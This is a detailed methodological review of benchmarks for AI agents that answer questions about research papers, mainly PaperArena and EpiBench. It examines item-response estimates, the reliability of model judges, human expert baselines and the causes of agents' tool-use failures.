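An agent with ability 0.5 has about an 18% chance ($1/(1 + e^{1.5})$) of correctly answering a question with difficulty 1.5 and discrimination 1.5. An agent with ability 2.5 has an 82% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances would be 38% and 62%, so a correct answer would be much weaker evidence of which agent is better.

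As *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations mean by capability, points out, two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates. The reason is visible in the equation that the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability has to satisfy, where $x_{ij}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\sum_i a_i x_{ij} = \sum_i a_i P_{ij}$$

The left side is the agent's score with each question weighted by its discrimination. The right side rises with ability, so a higher weighted score always means a higher ability estimate. For example, on a test with two questions of difficulty 0 and discriminations of 2 and 0.5, an agent that answers only one question correctly has an accuracy of 50% whichever question it is, but its estimated ability is about 0.86 if it is the first and about −0.86 if it is the second.

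If every question had the same discrimination, the left side would just count correct answers, and the ability ranking would match the accuracy ranking. Any extra information about which agent is better must come from the discrimination values, so its reliability depends on how well PaperArena's data can estimate them.

Nine models in two set-ups give at most 18 answers to each question. From these, the method has to estimate the agents' abilities and two parameters for each of 784 questions, or 1,568 question parameters in total. A model's two answers may also not be independent, since a model that can't read charts may fail the same question in both set-ups. Running everything three times doesn't solve this, because repeated queries to one model can reduce noise but do not add independent respondents (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large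 Language Models*). In the paper's simulations, the error of the question parameters shrank with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving it takes four times as many models.

Other groups ran into trouble with similarly small samples:

- *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) had 15 models, against a usual recommendation of at least 200 respondents for the two-parameter version. The fit did not converge, and the abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1.
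- With 12 models, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) found that difficulty estimates from the one-parameter version stayed stable when any one model was left out. The two-parameter estimates were unreliable.
- In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), the two-parameter version predicted answers no better than the one-parameter version, probably because too few models had taken the tests.

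Priors, which pull the estimates towards plausible values, can make such a fit more stable. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used them this way but acknowledged that they do not fully remove the problem of having many questions and few models. Priors also affect the estimates most where the data are weakest. If all 18 agents fail a question, the data show only that it is hard, and the prior largely determines its estimated difficulty.

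Even difficulty alone is uncertain for many questions. *Sample Size and Item Calibration [or Person Measure] Stability* gives a rule of thumb for the one-parameter version, which is that each question needs at least eight correct and eight wrong answers. With 18 agents, a question meets this only if 8 to 10 of them answer it correctly. The best agent answered 18% of the hard questions correctly, so the average hard question got at most three or four correct answers.

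PaperArena's estimates are still useful for broad patterns. The estimated difficulties of questions labelled easy, medium and hard form clearly separate peaks. This supports the annotators' labels, although the drop in accuracy across the three levels already supports them in much the same way. The estimates also show that some questions labelled medium were unexpectedly hard for the agents. Wang and colleagues interpret these as simple tasks that agents find difficult, but a wrong reference answer would produce the same pattern, so these questions would be worth checking by hand.

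Wang and colleagues also compare models' estimated ability with their accuracy. They conclude, citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that high accuracy doesn't guarantee stable performance on complex tasks. That may be true, but the accuracies on easy, medium and hard questions are stronger evidence for it than an ability estimate from so few models.

### Can a model mark the answers?

In PaperArena, GPT-4o marks each answer as correct or incorrect. An answer is correct if its conclusion is accurate and supported by valid reasoning, whatever its wording or format. To check GPT-4o's marking, people independently marked answers to the 200 questions that human experts had also attempted. They agreed with GPT-4o on all but three of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers (98.5%).

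Two judges can also agree by chance, especially if most answers deserve the same mark. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If both judges mark 38% of the answers correct, they would agree by chance on $0.38^2 + 0.62^2 = 0.529$ of them. Kappa is then $(0.985 - 0.529)/(1 - 0.529) = 0.97$, which matches the published value. For the human experts' answers, agreement was almost the same (98.0%), but kappa was lower (0.93) because most of those answers were correct, so the judges would have agreed more often by chance.

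These results are good enough that judge errors are unlikely to explain much of the gap between agents and people. They are weaker evidence for close rankings, because the published check covers only one of the nine models. The check also combines all question formats, although open answers, which make up 72 of the 200 questions, leave the most room for interpretation in grading. If all three disagreements were on open answers, agreement on those would be about 96%.

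EpiBench has a more obvious conflict of interest, since GPT-5.2 judged its own answers to questions it had drafted. Dong and colleagues point to their annotators' rewriting of the drafts, and they also checked the judge. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and two people with PhD-level training re-mark a 30% sample of the predictions from all eight models. The people did not see GPT-5.2's decisions.

| Judges compared | Agreement on questions | Kappa | Agreement on episodes | Kappa |
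|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 and people | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| The two people | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

The two models could disagree on some questions and still agree on every episode, because an episode with another wrong answer fails either way.

This is strong evidence that GPT-5.2 did not favour its own answers when marking. That is expected with objective questions, where the judge often only has to compare a string such as "ABC" with the reference. But the check can't show whether the references are right, so it would miss an error that GPT-5.2 made both in a draft answer and in the test. PaperArena has a milder version of this problem, since two of its three drafting models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, are among the nine it tests.

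### Scoring the evidence as well as the answer

EpiBench reports evidence correctness separately, so an agent can complete an episode without opening the required figures. *SIN-Bench* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes evidence part of the main score, under the slogan "No Evidence, No Score". It has 490 tasks based on single papers from a wide range of sciences. It tests reading without tools, and models get the paper's text and figures directly.

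In its question-answering task, a model has to give an answer and a chain of evidence, made up of figures with a short explanation of each. The score is the average of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- **Answer accuracy:** a model judge gives the answer 0 to 3 points, which are then divided by 3.
- **Matching:** for each cited figure that is also in the reference chain, the judge scores the explanation in the same way. Matching is the average of these scores.
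- **Relevance:** a cited figure counts as correct if it is in the reference chain and its explanation earns at least 2 of the 3 points. Relevance is the F1-score, which combines the share of cited figures that are correct ($p$) and the share of required figures that the model found ($r$) as $2pr/(p+r)$.
- **Logic:** this is the share of pairs of matching figures that appear in the right order.

Suppose the reference chain contains figures 1, 4 and 6, and a model answers correctly but cites figures 1, 6 and 3. Its explanation of figure 1 earns 3 points and its explanation of figure 6 earns 1, so the matching score is $(1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67$. Only figure 1 counts as correct, so the relevance score is 0.33. The two matching figures are in the right order, so the logic score is 1. The correct answer also scores 1, which makes the overall score 0.75.

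A model with a perfect answer and no evidence still gets a quarter of the points, so the formula falls short of the slogan. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the rule only limits what an unsupported answer can earn. When an answer needs just one figure, the overall score can't exceed 0.75 even with perfect evidence, because a single figure has no order and the logic part is then set to zero.

Including evidence in the score changes the ranking. GPT-5 had the highest answer accuracy (0.767, against 0.726 for Gemini 3 Pro), but Gemini 3 Pro had the higher overall score (0.567 against 0.522). Ren and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 relied more on prior knowledge. GPT-5 might also have used the right figures but cited them badly. SIN-Bench can't rule this out because it scores only the evidence that a model reports. EpiBench doesn't depend on the model's report because its tool logs record what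 the agent opened, though they can't show how much of that material the agent used.

Asking agents to cite evidence may also affect their answers. Gemini 3 Pro's answer accuracy was 0.694 when it only had to answer and 0.726 when it also had to cite evidence, although the difference is small for a set of 158 questions.

Evidence is harder to score than answers. SIN-Bench uses Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as its judge. On the question-answering task, the judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.90 for answers and 0.81 for explanations of figures. A high correlation does not rule out a judge that is consistently too generous, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

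Another task in SIN-Bench suggests that larger models would have trouble with this too. In this task, the model judges whether a chain of evidence is enough to support an answer. GPT-5 rejected all 24 chains that were clearly irrelevant, but only 5 of 24 in which the answer was correct and the evidence fell slightly short. Guessing would have rejected about half. Some of these near misses may be debatable, because Ren and colleagues chose them from examples where a panel of models had failed to agree that the evidence was sufficient.

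## How far behind human experts are agents on the hardest questions?

On PaperArena's hard questions, the best agent, which used a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18%, while a small group of PhD candidates scored 76%. On EpiBench, the best agent, which used GPT-5.2 from late 2025, completed 40% of the episodes, while PhD-level experts completed 85%. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results for newer models on either benchmark, so both gaps are for agents that are at least a year old.

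### Results for PaperArena's nine models

Wang and colleagues report accuracy for each combination of answer format and difficulty. The last column below adds up each model's correct answers to the 249 hard questions across the three formats.

| Model (date of version) | One agent, all questions | Manager and workers, all questions | Manager and workers, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 36.1% | 38.8% | 18.5% (46 correct) |
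| o4-mini-high (April 2025) | 33.9% | 37.4% | 18.1% (45) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 16.9% (42) |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 30.6% | 34.6% | 15.3% (38) |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (July 2025) | 30.0% | 34.3% | 15.3% (38) |
| GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | 27.2% | 30.7% | 12.9% (32) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 24.6% | 29.3% | 11.6% (29) |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (July 2025) | 23.5% | 28.8% | 11.6% (29) |
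| Kimi-K2-Instruct (July 2025) | 22.3% | 26.3% | 9.6% (24) |

All nine models scored 2.6 to 5.4 points higher with a manager and workers than as a single agent. On the hard questions, o4-mini-high went from 36 correct answers to 45, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 43 to 46, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 42 either way. The top three models are too close to rank on these questions, because a difference of four answers out of 249 could easily be chance.

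Every model's score on hard questions was less than half its overall score, and the weaker models lost proportionally more. For Kimi-K2-Instruct, the hard-question score was 37% of the overall score, compared with 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Comparing hard questions with hard questions

Wang and colleagues' introduction compares two of the best agent's scores, 38.78% overall and 18.47% on hard questions, with a single human score of 83.5%. The overall comparison is reasonable, but the comparison on hard questions makes the gap look too large, because the human score comes from a set of 200 questions, 137 of which were easy or medium. People, like agents, do worse on hard questions, so the human score on those questions is the right comparison for the agent's 18.47%.

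The paper doesn't report that score, but readers can calculate it from the published percentages and the number of questions in each group. For example, the PhD candidates scored 71.43% on seven hard multiple-choice questions, so they answered five correctly.

| Hard questions | PhD candidates | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 5 of 7 (71.4%) | 9 of 27 (33.3%) |
| Concise answer | 15 of 22 (68.2%) | 18 of 82 (22.0%) |
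| Open answer | 28 of 34 (82.4%) | 19 of 140 (13.6%) |

Adding up the rows gives the two scores:

$$\frac{5+15+28}{7+22+34} = \frac{48}{63} = 76.2\% \qquad \frac{9+18+19}{27+82+140} = \frac{46}{249} = 18.5\%$$

The gap on hard questions is therefore 57.7 points, about 7 points smaller than the usual comparison (83.5% against 18.47%) suggests. The same calculation for the other levels shows how the gap grows with difficulty. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far each score might be from the true value given the limited number of questions. They use Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest formula for small samples.

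| Difficulty | PhD candidates | Best agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36 of 40: 90.0% (77–96%) | 105 of 167: 62.9% (55–70%) | 27 points |
| Medium | 83 of 97: 85.6% (77–91%) | 153 of 368: 41.6% (37–47%) | 44 points |
| Hard | 48 of 63: 76.2% (64–85%) | 46 of 249: 18.5% (14–24%) | 58 points |
| All | 167 of 200: 83.5% (78–88%) | 304 of 784: 38.8% (35–42%) | 45 points |

On hard questions, the 95% interval for the gap between the agent and the people is about 45 to 68 points, so chance can't explain the gap. The agent scored 44 points lower on hard questions than on easy ones, while the people scored 14 points lower.

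The agent's score covers all 249 hard questions, while the human score covers only 63 of them. The two sets have a similar mix of formats, with open-answer questions making up 54% of the human set and 56% of the full set. Reweighting the human results to match the full set's mix raises the human score only from 76.2% to 76.5%.

The 63 questions could also differ in ways that format and difficulty labels don't capture. If they were a random sample of the hard questions, the agent would have answered about 12 of them correctly, and very likely between 6 and 17. The gap on identical questions would then be between 49 and 67 points. Wang and colleagues could settle this by publishing how many of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were correct at each difficulty level, since they already have its answers to all 200 questions from their check of the model judge.

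### Open answers

Among the hard questions, people did best on the ones that call for an explanatory paragraph (82.4%), and the agent did worst on them (13.6%). The gap was 69 points, compared with 46 for concise answers and 38 for multiple choice.

The agent's low score on open answers is probably a real weakness. It answered 27 of the other 109 hard questions correctly (24.8%), and the 11-point gap is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce with this many questions. Guessing may have helped on the multiple-choice questions, where the agent scored 33.3% and picking at random among the four options would score 25%. An explanatory paragraph also leaves more room for error, since the judge requires both an accurate conclusion and valid reasoning.

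It is less clear that people find open questions easier than those with concise answers. They answered 28 of 34 open questions correctly (confidence interval 67–92%) and 15 of 22 concise-answer questions (47–84%), and the two intervals overlap a lot.

Bias in the judge can't account for the 69-point gap. GPT-4o judged the PhD candidates' answers, and the candidates could also use it to understand documents. If they pasted its wording into their answers, it might have scored them too highly. But when Wang and colleagues checked the judge, human judgements matched GPT-4o's on 98% of the candidates' answers, so at most four of the 200 are in dispute.

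Leaving out open-answer questions, in case their marking is unreliable, reduces the gap on hard questions from 58 percentage points to 44. People answered 20 of 29 correctly (69.0%), and the agent answered 27 of 109 (24.8%).

The leaderboard on the PaperArena project page is a poor source for scores by question format. Its overall scores match the paper, but its format scores don't. For example, it lists 35.55% for the best agent's concise answers, whereas the percentages in the paper imply 164 correct out of 373, or 44.0%.

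### Results on EpiBench

The table gives the published success rates on EpiBench and the number of episodes each rate implies. One wrong answer fails the whole episode.

| | All episodes | Hard episodes |
|---|---|---|
| PhD experts | 85.1% (80 of 94) | 81.4% (48 of 59) |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.6% (40 of 101) | 29.2% (19 of 65) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.4% (35 of 99) | 26.2% (17 of 65) |
| GPT-5-Mini | 24.5% (25 of 102) | 21.5% (14 of 65) |
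| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.7% (15 of 102) | 7.7% (5 of 65) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 13.7% (14 of 102) | 3.2% (2 of 62) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 12.7% (13 of 102) | 8.2% (4 of 49) |
| Grok-4.1 | 9.8% (10 of 102) | 6.3% (4 of 63) |
| GLM-4.5V | 2.9% (3 of 102) | 0% (0 of 65) |

GPT-5.2 trails the experts by 46 points overall (95% interval roughly 33–56) and by 52 points on hard episodes (95% interval roughly 35–65).

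The figures for hard questions are less reliable than the overall ones because the number of hard episodes varies between rows, and only one row matches the stated 63. The counts for five of the eight models fit a split of 37 easy and 65 hard episodes, if GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.5 are missing a few easy ones. The experts' 59 hard episodes could be an incomplete set whether the full number is 63 or 65. The counts may vary because some episodes changed label between runs.

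Moving an episode from easy to hard doesn't change the overall score, so that score avoids the problem. It has a smaller problem of its own, which is that eight episodes are missing from the experts' total and one from GPT-5.2's. The missing episodes can only shift the results within limits:

- If the experts had failed all eight, they would have completed 80 of 102 episodes (78.4%). If they had solved all eight, they would have completed 88 (86.3%).
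- GPT-5.2 would have completed 40 or 41 of 102, which is 39.2% or 40.2%.

So on the full set of 102 episodes, the gap would be at least 38 points and at most 47.

The same test gives a similar result for hard episodes, assuming there are 65 of them. Six would then be missing, but even if the experts had failed all six, they would have completed 48 of 65 (73.8%), 45 points ahead of GPT-5.2.

### Where the EpiBench gap comes from

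GPT-5.2 comes close to human experts on most EpiBench questions but falls far behind on the final ones. It trailed the experts by 8 points on the earlier questions (87.6% against 96.0%) and by 36 points on the final questions (59.4% against 95.7%). The experts scored about the same on both.

It would be easy to conclude that the final question accounts for nearly the whole gap, but small deficits on the earlier questions add up too. In an episode with four earlier questions and independent errors, the expected success rates would be:

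| | Earlier questions | Final question | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 as it is | 87.6% | 59.4% | 35% |
| With the experts' score on earlier questions | 96.0% | 59.4% | 50% |
| With the experts' score on final questions | 87.6% | 95.7% | 56% |
| With both | 96.0% | 95.7% | 81% |

Closing an 8-point gap on the earlier questions would therefore help about 70% as much as closing a 36-point gap on the final one. An agent that matched the experts at combining evidence would still fail more than 40% of these episodes.

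When GPT-5.2 failed an episode, it was more likely than the experts to get the final question wrong. The experts failed 14 episodes but got only four final questions wrong, so in at least ten they made a mistake earlier and still reached the right final answer. GPT-5.2 failed 61 episodes and got the final question wrong in 41 of them.

GPT-5.2's lead over the other models comes entirely from the earlier questions in the hard episodes. On the final questions in those episodes, GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.5 each answered 32 of 65 correctly, and the smaller GPT-5-Mini answered 33.

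### Who the human experts were

A human baseline depends on who took the test and under what conditions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* as a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but they point out that much of it applies to other fields. Under this standard, a report should describe the people who took the test and how the researchers recruited them, give their results and any differences between their test and the AI's, and explain how the researchers got them to perform well.

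| | PaperArena | EpiBench |
|---|---|---|
| People | Three computer science PhD candidates | Two PhD-level experts |
| Questions | 200 of 784 | 94 of 102 episodes, judging by the percentages |
| Tools | Standard tools, including GPT-4o, web search and Python | The same tools as the agents |
| Time | 16 hours over two days | About 39 hours in total |

The confidence intervals above account for the limited number of questions, but not for the limited number of people who answered them. Both benchmarks probably counted only one human answer per question. PaperArena's nine human percentages all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, which would almost certainly not have happened if it had averaged three people's scores. The published results therefore don't show how much one person's performance differed from another's.

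If PhD candidates' ability on hard questions varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of three people would have a standard error of $10/\sqrt{3} = 5.8$ points. The 63 questions contribute a standard error of 5.4 points, and the two combine to $\sqrt{5.8^2 + 5.4^2} = 7.9$. The 95% interval for the human score would widen from 64–85% to about 61–92%. Even at the bottom of that range, people would be far ahead of the agent's 18.5%.

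Wang and colleagues call the three candidates "Ph.D. experts" in their results table. The candidates knew computer science, but the papers cover eight areas, from reinforcement learning to information retrieval, and three people are unlikely to know all eight well. Specialists answering questions in their own areas might do better.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a very different group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample would suit a claim about general human-level ability, but it would be of little use here because most adults have never had to find a baseline score in a machine learning paper.

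If the three PaperArena candidates divided the 200 questions equally, 16 hours each would give them about 14 minutes per question. If all three attempted every question and then agreed on an answer, each had less than five minutes per question. Even 14 minutes is short for a hard question that requires finding and reading a second paper, so lack of time may explain some of their 15 wrong answers on hard questions.

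The EpiBench experts took about 25 minutes per episode, or typically about five minutes per question, while GPT-5.2 took about six minutes per episode. Dong and colleagues see this speed as a reason to keep improving such agents, because even a moderate increase in reliability could save researchers a lot of time.

The human experts' score on PaperArena comes from people working with GPT-4o, so it doesn't show what they could do alone. GPT-4o might have raised their score by helping them get through long papers quickly, or lowered it if they trusted a wrong summary. For someone deciding whether to give a question to an agent, a person with an AI assistant is arguably the right comparison, because many researchers work that way. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now as outdated as the agents in the test.

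*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build AI applications, also let its two human participants use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It compared the agent with each person's attempt separately. The agent did worse than the stronger attempt on most tasks, but did not consistently do worse than both. With only two or three people, a conclusion can depend on which person is the baseline, and averages or pooled answers hide this.

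*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also advises giving people the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. EpiBench comes closer to this than PaperArena. PaperArena's agents could query a database of conference papers, which isn't among the tools listed for the human participants. Without it, a person could take a long time to answer questions about how many papers a conference accepted on some topic. The people had advantages of their own, such as seeing charts themselves, while several of the agents relied on descriptions by GPT-4o.

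### A stronger human baseline

*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems judge which machine learning experiments to run, uses a more demanding baseline, the best human attempt at each task. The 24 participants had research experience directly related to their tasks, and each was paid to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing budget and time limit as the AI. They could use an AI model to write code, but not to design experiments or interpret the results.

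Counting the best human attempt at each question gives a much higher baseline. If two people each answered 76.2% of PaperArena's hard questions correctly and their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on $1 - 0.238^2 = 94\%$ of the questions. The real figure would be lower, because people tend to fail the same difficult questions and nobody can get credit when the reference answer is wrong. Still, "human expert performance" on the same questions could mean 76% or something closer to 90%, depending on whether it counts one person's attempt or the better of two.

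Test conditions can also change the human score a great deal. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer questions about images under different viewing conditions. On the same questions, accuracy was 14 points higher when people read the question first and viewed the image with no time limit than when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question. The difference was 24 points on one of the ten sets of questions. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who had no time limit.

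PaperArena didn't test anyone under conditions as extreme as an 80-millisecond glimpse, so its test conditions probably affected its results less. Even if correcting for them narrowed the gap on hard questions by the full 24 points, the agent would still be 34 points behind.

Kang and colleagues found a larger discrepancy for V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images. Its published human score is 98.95%, but people in the new study reached at most 60.6%, probably because they couldn't zoom in. The two scores are only roughly comparable because they come from different question samples and answer formats. The case is still relevant to papers with dense charts, where being able to enlarge a figure is a clear advantage. Kang and colleagues recommend allowing zoom for such questions and using the same questions, options and scoring for people and models.

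PaperArena and EpiBench report their human baselines fairly well compared with other benchmarks. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested, and only one stated a time limit. *AppSci-Bench* also notes that baselines without AI are rare in benchmarks for agents.

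People were far ahead of these agents, and that finding holds despite the weaknesses of the two human baselines. More time and more specialised knowledge would probably raise the human scores and widen the gaps. The baselines are too imprecise to show, for example, that agents are further behind on PaperArena than on EpiBench. The two benchmarks also count success differently, so their gaps are not on the same scale.

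### Newer models

The scores can go out of date quickly, but the PaperArena leaderboard lists only the nine models from the paper, and EpiBench's published results cover only the original eight.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model on PaperArena, but on EpiBench it completed only 14.7% of episodes, 70 points behind the experts. GPT-5.2, the best agent on EpiBench and about half a year newer, was 46 points behind, a gap about a third smaller. GPT-5.2 may have had an advantage because it drafted the questions, but Kimi-K2.5, from early 2026, didn't draft them and was 50 points behind. However, one newer model, Grok-4.1 from November 2025, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

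On PaperArena's hard questions, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 22 correctly as a single agent, and the company's Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, answered 42.

Current agents are therefore probably closer to the human scores than the published results suggest, and may be much closer. How much closer is unknown, because neither comparison is a sound basis for projecting a score for late 2026.

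Rerunning the tests would not take long. GPT-5.2's full EpiBench run took about ten hours and used 23 million tokens. A new run should include at least one of the original models, so that a change in the harness or in the websites the agents search isn't mistaken for progress.

If agents approach the human scores, the human baselines will need more work too. An agent that scored 75% on PaperArena's hard questions would fall in the middle of the current human interval of 64–85%, so nobody could tell whether it was better or worse than the three candidates. Having people answer all 249 hard questions would narrow that interval to about 5 points either side, but only testing more people can show how much another group of experts' scores would differ.

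## Why do agents choose and combine tools badly?

Agents plan poorly and also carry out good plans badly. A single agent on PaperArena did better when its prompt contained the minimal tool chain, so planning was part of the problem. Even then, it made unneeded or faulty calls and was less efficient on longer chains. Tests from late 2026 suggest that many newer agents still struggle to decide when to stop.

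A wrong final answer doesn't show which part of the work failed. In the 62-against-58 problem, the agent has to compare a bar in paper A with a table entry in paper B, and it could go wrong in at least six ways:

| Part of the work | A possible mistake |
|---|---|
| Planning | The agent takes the older method's score from paper A and never opens paper B |
| Choosing a tool | It searches the web for the score instead of looking up the citation |
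| Respecting dependencies | It calls the figure analyzer before parsing paper A, so it has no figure to analyze |
| Filling in inputs | It sends the table analyzer an identifier that doesn't exist |
| Recovering from errors | A download fails, and it repeats the same call |
| Stopping | It has both numbers but keeps searching, or it answers after finding only one |

### Too much code and too many searches

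Wang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's tool calls as a single agent with those in the minimal chains. The agent used the code executor more than five times as often as the chains required, and the web searcher more than twice as often. It used the PDF parser about as often as they required.

Wang and colleagues interpret the extra code as trial and error, and the extra searches as agents exploring instead of writing precise queries. This fits how the tools work, because an agent can always rewrite a script or reword a query, whereas the parser needs only a file's location and either works or fails. But code and web search can also replace more specialised tools, so some of the extra use probably reflects a harmless preference for flexible tools.

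Zhao and colleagues saw a similar preference in PaperMind. On its two tasks that involve tools, models relied more on general web search than on a tool for retrieving academic preprints.

Unneeded calls are only part of the problem. Multiplying PaperArena's average number of calls by its efficiency (the share of calls that belong to the minimal chain) gives a rough count of the useful ones:

| | Calls per question | In the minimal chain | Other calls |
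|---|---|---|---|
| PhD candidates | 6.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one agent | 9.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| o4-mini-high, one agent | 10.6 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct, one agent | 12.9 | 3.0 | 9.8 |

The middle column is probably a little too high for the agents, because long runs tend to be less efficient. Even so, the agents made far more calls than the PhD candidates but fewer of the necessary ones. A harness that only blocked unneeded calls would therefore not stop agents from skipping necessary ones.

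### PaperArena's four types of failure

Wang and colleagues inspected tool outputs, error messages and the agents' next actions for five models running as single agents, and sorted the failures into four types. The examples below apply their definitions to the 62-against-58 problem, and the average is over all five models.

| Type | Example | Average | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
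| Redundant action | Reading the table in paper B again after already getting 58 from it | 31% | 38% | 19% |
| Parameter error | Giving the code executor a badly formatted input | 29% | 24% | 39% |
| Logical error | Asking for a figure before parsing the PDF | 26% | 23% | 28% |
| Tool failure | The parser crashes on a valid file | 15% | 15% | 14% |

Tool faults caused slightly under 15% of failures on average, so most failures came from how the agents used the tools. The share was slightly higher for GPT-4.1 (15.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (16.3%).

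The three proprietary models had a larger share of redundant actions (37–39%) than the two open ones (19–20%). Wang and colleagues suggest that proprietary models with extended reasoning are prone to redundant actions because they overthink and check information they already have, but this explanation doesn't fit the results well. GPT-4.1, which doesn't use extended reasoning, had the largest share (39%), while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which does, had only 20%.

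These are shares of each model's own failures, so a model that makes few parameter errors will have a larger share of redundant actions even if it makes no more of them. Comparing each type of error with the number of tool failures avoids this problem, assuming the tools fail about equally often for every model. For every tool failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.6 redundant actions and 1.6 parameter errors, while the open model Qwen3-235B-Instruct had 1.3 redundant actions and 2.7 parameter errors. The difference between the models therefore looks real, with Qwen having more trouble writing valid calls and Gemini making more unnecessary ones.

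None of the four types clearly fits an agent that never tries to open paper B, or one that makes every call correctly but then misreads the chart. Redundant calls rarely make an answer wrong by themselves, so eliminating all of them might save a lot of time without improving accuracy much.

EpiBench's error analysis supports this. Dong and colleagues labeled each failed episode by the earliest error in its trace. Step limits, crashed tools and parsing problems together accounted for only about 3% of errors. The rest came from failing to find the right paper, misreading evidence, reasoning badly or failing to reuse what the agent had already found. EpiBench has fewer tools than PaperArena and so fewer ways to misuse them, but their results probably differ mainly because PaperArena's analysis includes problems that don't necessarily make an agent fail.

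### Giving an agent the plan

The most informative experiment separates planning from execution. Wang and colleagues put the minimal tool chain for each question into a single agent's prompt. This agent performed better and more efficiently than the set-up with a manager and workers, in which the manager has to devise its own plan. However, its efficiency still fell as the questions became more complex.

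Wang and colleagues conclude that agents plan poorly and, separately, make mistakes such as supplying wrong inputs even when the plan is good. The second conclusion is stronger because the agent with a good plan knew which tools to call and in what order, so any waste had to come from how it made the calls or from departing from the plan.

Efficiency also clearly declined as chains got longer, which means that calls go wrong more often in longer chains. If one call in five failed at random and the agent repeated it until it worked, efficiency would average about 83% on a 4-call chain and 82% on a 10-call chain, because failed calls would grow roughly in proportion to useful ones. An early mistake might cause later ones, for example if the agent picks the wrong citation and then parses the wrong paper. The context also fills up, and the individual steps of complex questions may be harder.

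Some departures from the plan may have been sensible, since about a quarter of the PhD candidates' calls also fell outside the minimal chains.

The conclusion about planning is less certain, because a tool chain also contains hints about the answer. For the 62-against-58 problem, the chain would be:

PDF parser → figure analyzer → citation searcher → PDF parser → table analyzer → code executor

The agent can tell from this that the first number is in a figure, the second is in a table in a cited paper, and the answer needs a calculation. It still has to find the right figure, citation and formula, but the chain restores some of the information that the annotators had removed from the questions. An agent unsure whether "the accuracy originally published" means the value quoted in paper A or the one in paper B can also infer which is meant from the citation searcher in the chain.

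PaperMind suggests how much such hints can help. When Zhao and colleagues told models which external source a question depended on, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from a model judge rose from 2.99 to 3.75 out of 5, and its tool calls fell from 4.7 to 3.9 per question. The small open model Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct improved only from 2.45 to 2.68. (Zhao and colleagues also report a higher F1-score for Gemini, but this can't be right as published, because its F1-score fell in all seven fields.) Naming a source reveals more than naming a type of tool, so hints probably helped less in PaperArena.

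Another weakness of the comparison with the manager is that some of the gap may come from details workers left out of their reports rather than from a worse plan.

One useful further test would give the manager the same tool chain, so that both set-ups had the same plan. Another would give a single agent the hints but not the order of the tools, for example by telling it that the answer needs a figure from this paper and a table from a cited one. If that agent did as well as the one with the full chain, the hints would explain the improvement.

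### More agents and more attempts

Using a manager and workers raised accuracy on PaperArena by an average of 3.8 points. The gain was larger for models without extended reasoning (4.5 points) than for models with it (3.3 points). This may be because the manager does planning that reasoning models already do for themselves, but with nine models the difference could be chance.

Efficiency also rose for eight of the nine models, seemingly mainly because they made fewer unneeded calls, since a worker with a narrow task has less reason to explore. For o4-mini-high, unneeded calls fell from about 6.9 to 4.7 per question, while calls that matched the minimal chain stayed almost the same (3.7 and 3.6). GPT-4.1 was the exception. Its efficiency fell slightly, but its accuracy rose by four points.

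Majority voting over repeated attempts also improved accuracy. With it, models without extended reasoning could match or beat a single attempt by models with extended reasoning. Most of the gain came from the first few extra attempts, while the cost rose almost in proportion to the number of attempts.

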